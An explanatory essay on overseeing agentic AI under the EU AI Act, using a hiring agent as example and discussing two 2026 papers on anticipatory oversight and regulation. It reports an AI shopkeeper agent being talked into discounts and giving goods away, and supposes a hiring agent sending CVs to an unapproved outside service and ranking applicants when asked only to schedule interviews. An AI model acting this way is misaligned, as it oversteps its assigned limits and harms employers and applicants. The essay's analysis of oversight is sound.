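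*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in overseeing agents. Intervening on individual actions takes away the agent's autonomy, while reviewing overall patterns is too coarse to prevent harms that become visible only afterwards.

An experiment by the AI company Anthropic shows how an agent can fail gradually. In 2025 the company had its model Claude run a small office shop. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that the agent found suitable products but sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts when employees asked for them and lost money over the month. A later version with better models and oversight tools did much better in Anthropic's offices, but it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices. These are early systems, and running a shop is different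 from hiring, but job applicants, like the shop's customers, have a reason to look for ways to influence an agent.

### Setting limits before the agent starts

Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the oversight to before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, the person responsible writes a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and conditions for involving a human, and the agent works within it. Afterwards, the person inspects the logs and the agent's reasons for its choices, and improves the agenda for the next task.

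For the warehouse post, the agenda could require the agent to:

- never reject an applicant for replying late
- pass any CV it cannot fully read to a recruiter
- stop if the shortlisting rates of men and women differ by more than an agreed amount
- hold all rejections for two days so that a recruiter can review them

The paper draws on research into automated machinery, in which a supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. Monitoring becomes harder as automation increases, so planning and learning matter more. The comparison with managing people is limited because a manager can explain to a new recruiter why fair treatment matters and check that they have understood, while an AI agent has no professional training or shared experience to draw on. The employer therefore has to make commitments such as fair treatment explicit.

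Baum and colleagues consider this approach arguably compatible with Article 14. It is compatible if it supplements other controls, because written instructions alone do not let an overseer disregard the agent's output or stop it. The proposal also keeps human intervention for cases that meet the agenda's conditions, so an employer that wrote an agenda and then left the agent unattended would be implementing only part of the proposal.

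The paper addresses the objection that an agenda could create an illusion of control. It identifies four steps that can fail: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. The employer might forget to mention late replies, or write "treat applicants fairly", which the agent could interpret in many ways. The agent might break a clear rule, and the person reading the logs might not notice. The experiments on human reviewers are a reason for caution about inspection. The proposal is also a philosophical account that has not been tested as a method.

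Another objection is that the proposal exposes people to moral luck. Under the proposal, whoever sets the agenda must answer for what the agent does, even if they are not at fault, because they could have taken precautions. Suppose two equally careful employers write identical agendas, and a gap in the agendas harms an applicant to only one of them. Only that employer has a harm to answer for. This is easier to accept if answering means explaining and putting things right than if it means punishment.

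### Agents that outgrow their assigned roles

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond oversight. The Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable and that people have clearly defined roles. An agent that chooses its own tools can undermine all three assumptions. For example, the hiring agent might find an outside scoring service halfway through its task and send it the CVs. If the agent is a high-risk system and the service becomes part of it, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the agent's provider and the service's supplier, but neither may have known that the agent would use the service.

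The paper concludes that rules built around separate models and systems will probably miss risks that arise in use, and that occasional checks do not equip regulators to oversee agents. This criticism is strongest for agents that are not high-risk. It is weaker for hiring, where Article 26 already regulates how the employer uses the system. More continuous supervision would also need expertise and money that, according to the paper, governments struggle to provide.

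Even in hiring, though, an agent may take on a high-risk task that nobody gave it. Suppose the employer asks a general-purpose agent only to arrange interviews for the warehouse post. There are ten slots and 400 applicants, so the agent ranks the CVs and invites the top ten. Article 25(1)(c) applies to someone who modifies a system's intended purpose, and the employer can argue that it did not do so because it never chose to have AI select applicants. An authority could reply that the employer gave the agent a task it could not complete without selecting people. The employer can avoid this dispute by having a recruiter choose the ten applicants first, then giving the agent their names and no access to the other CVs.
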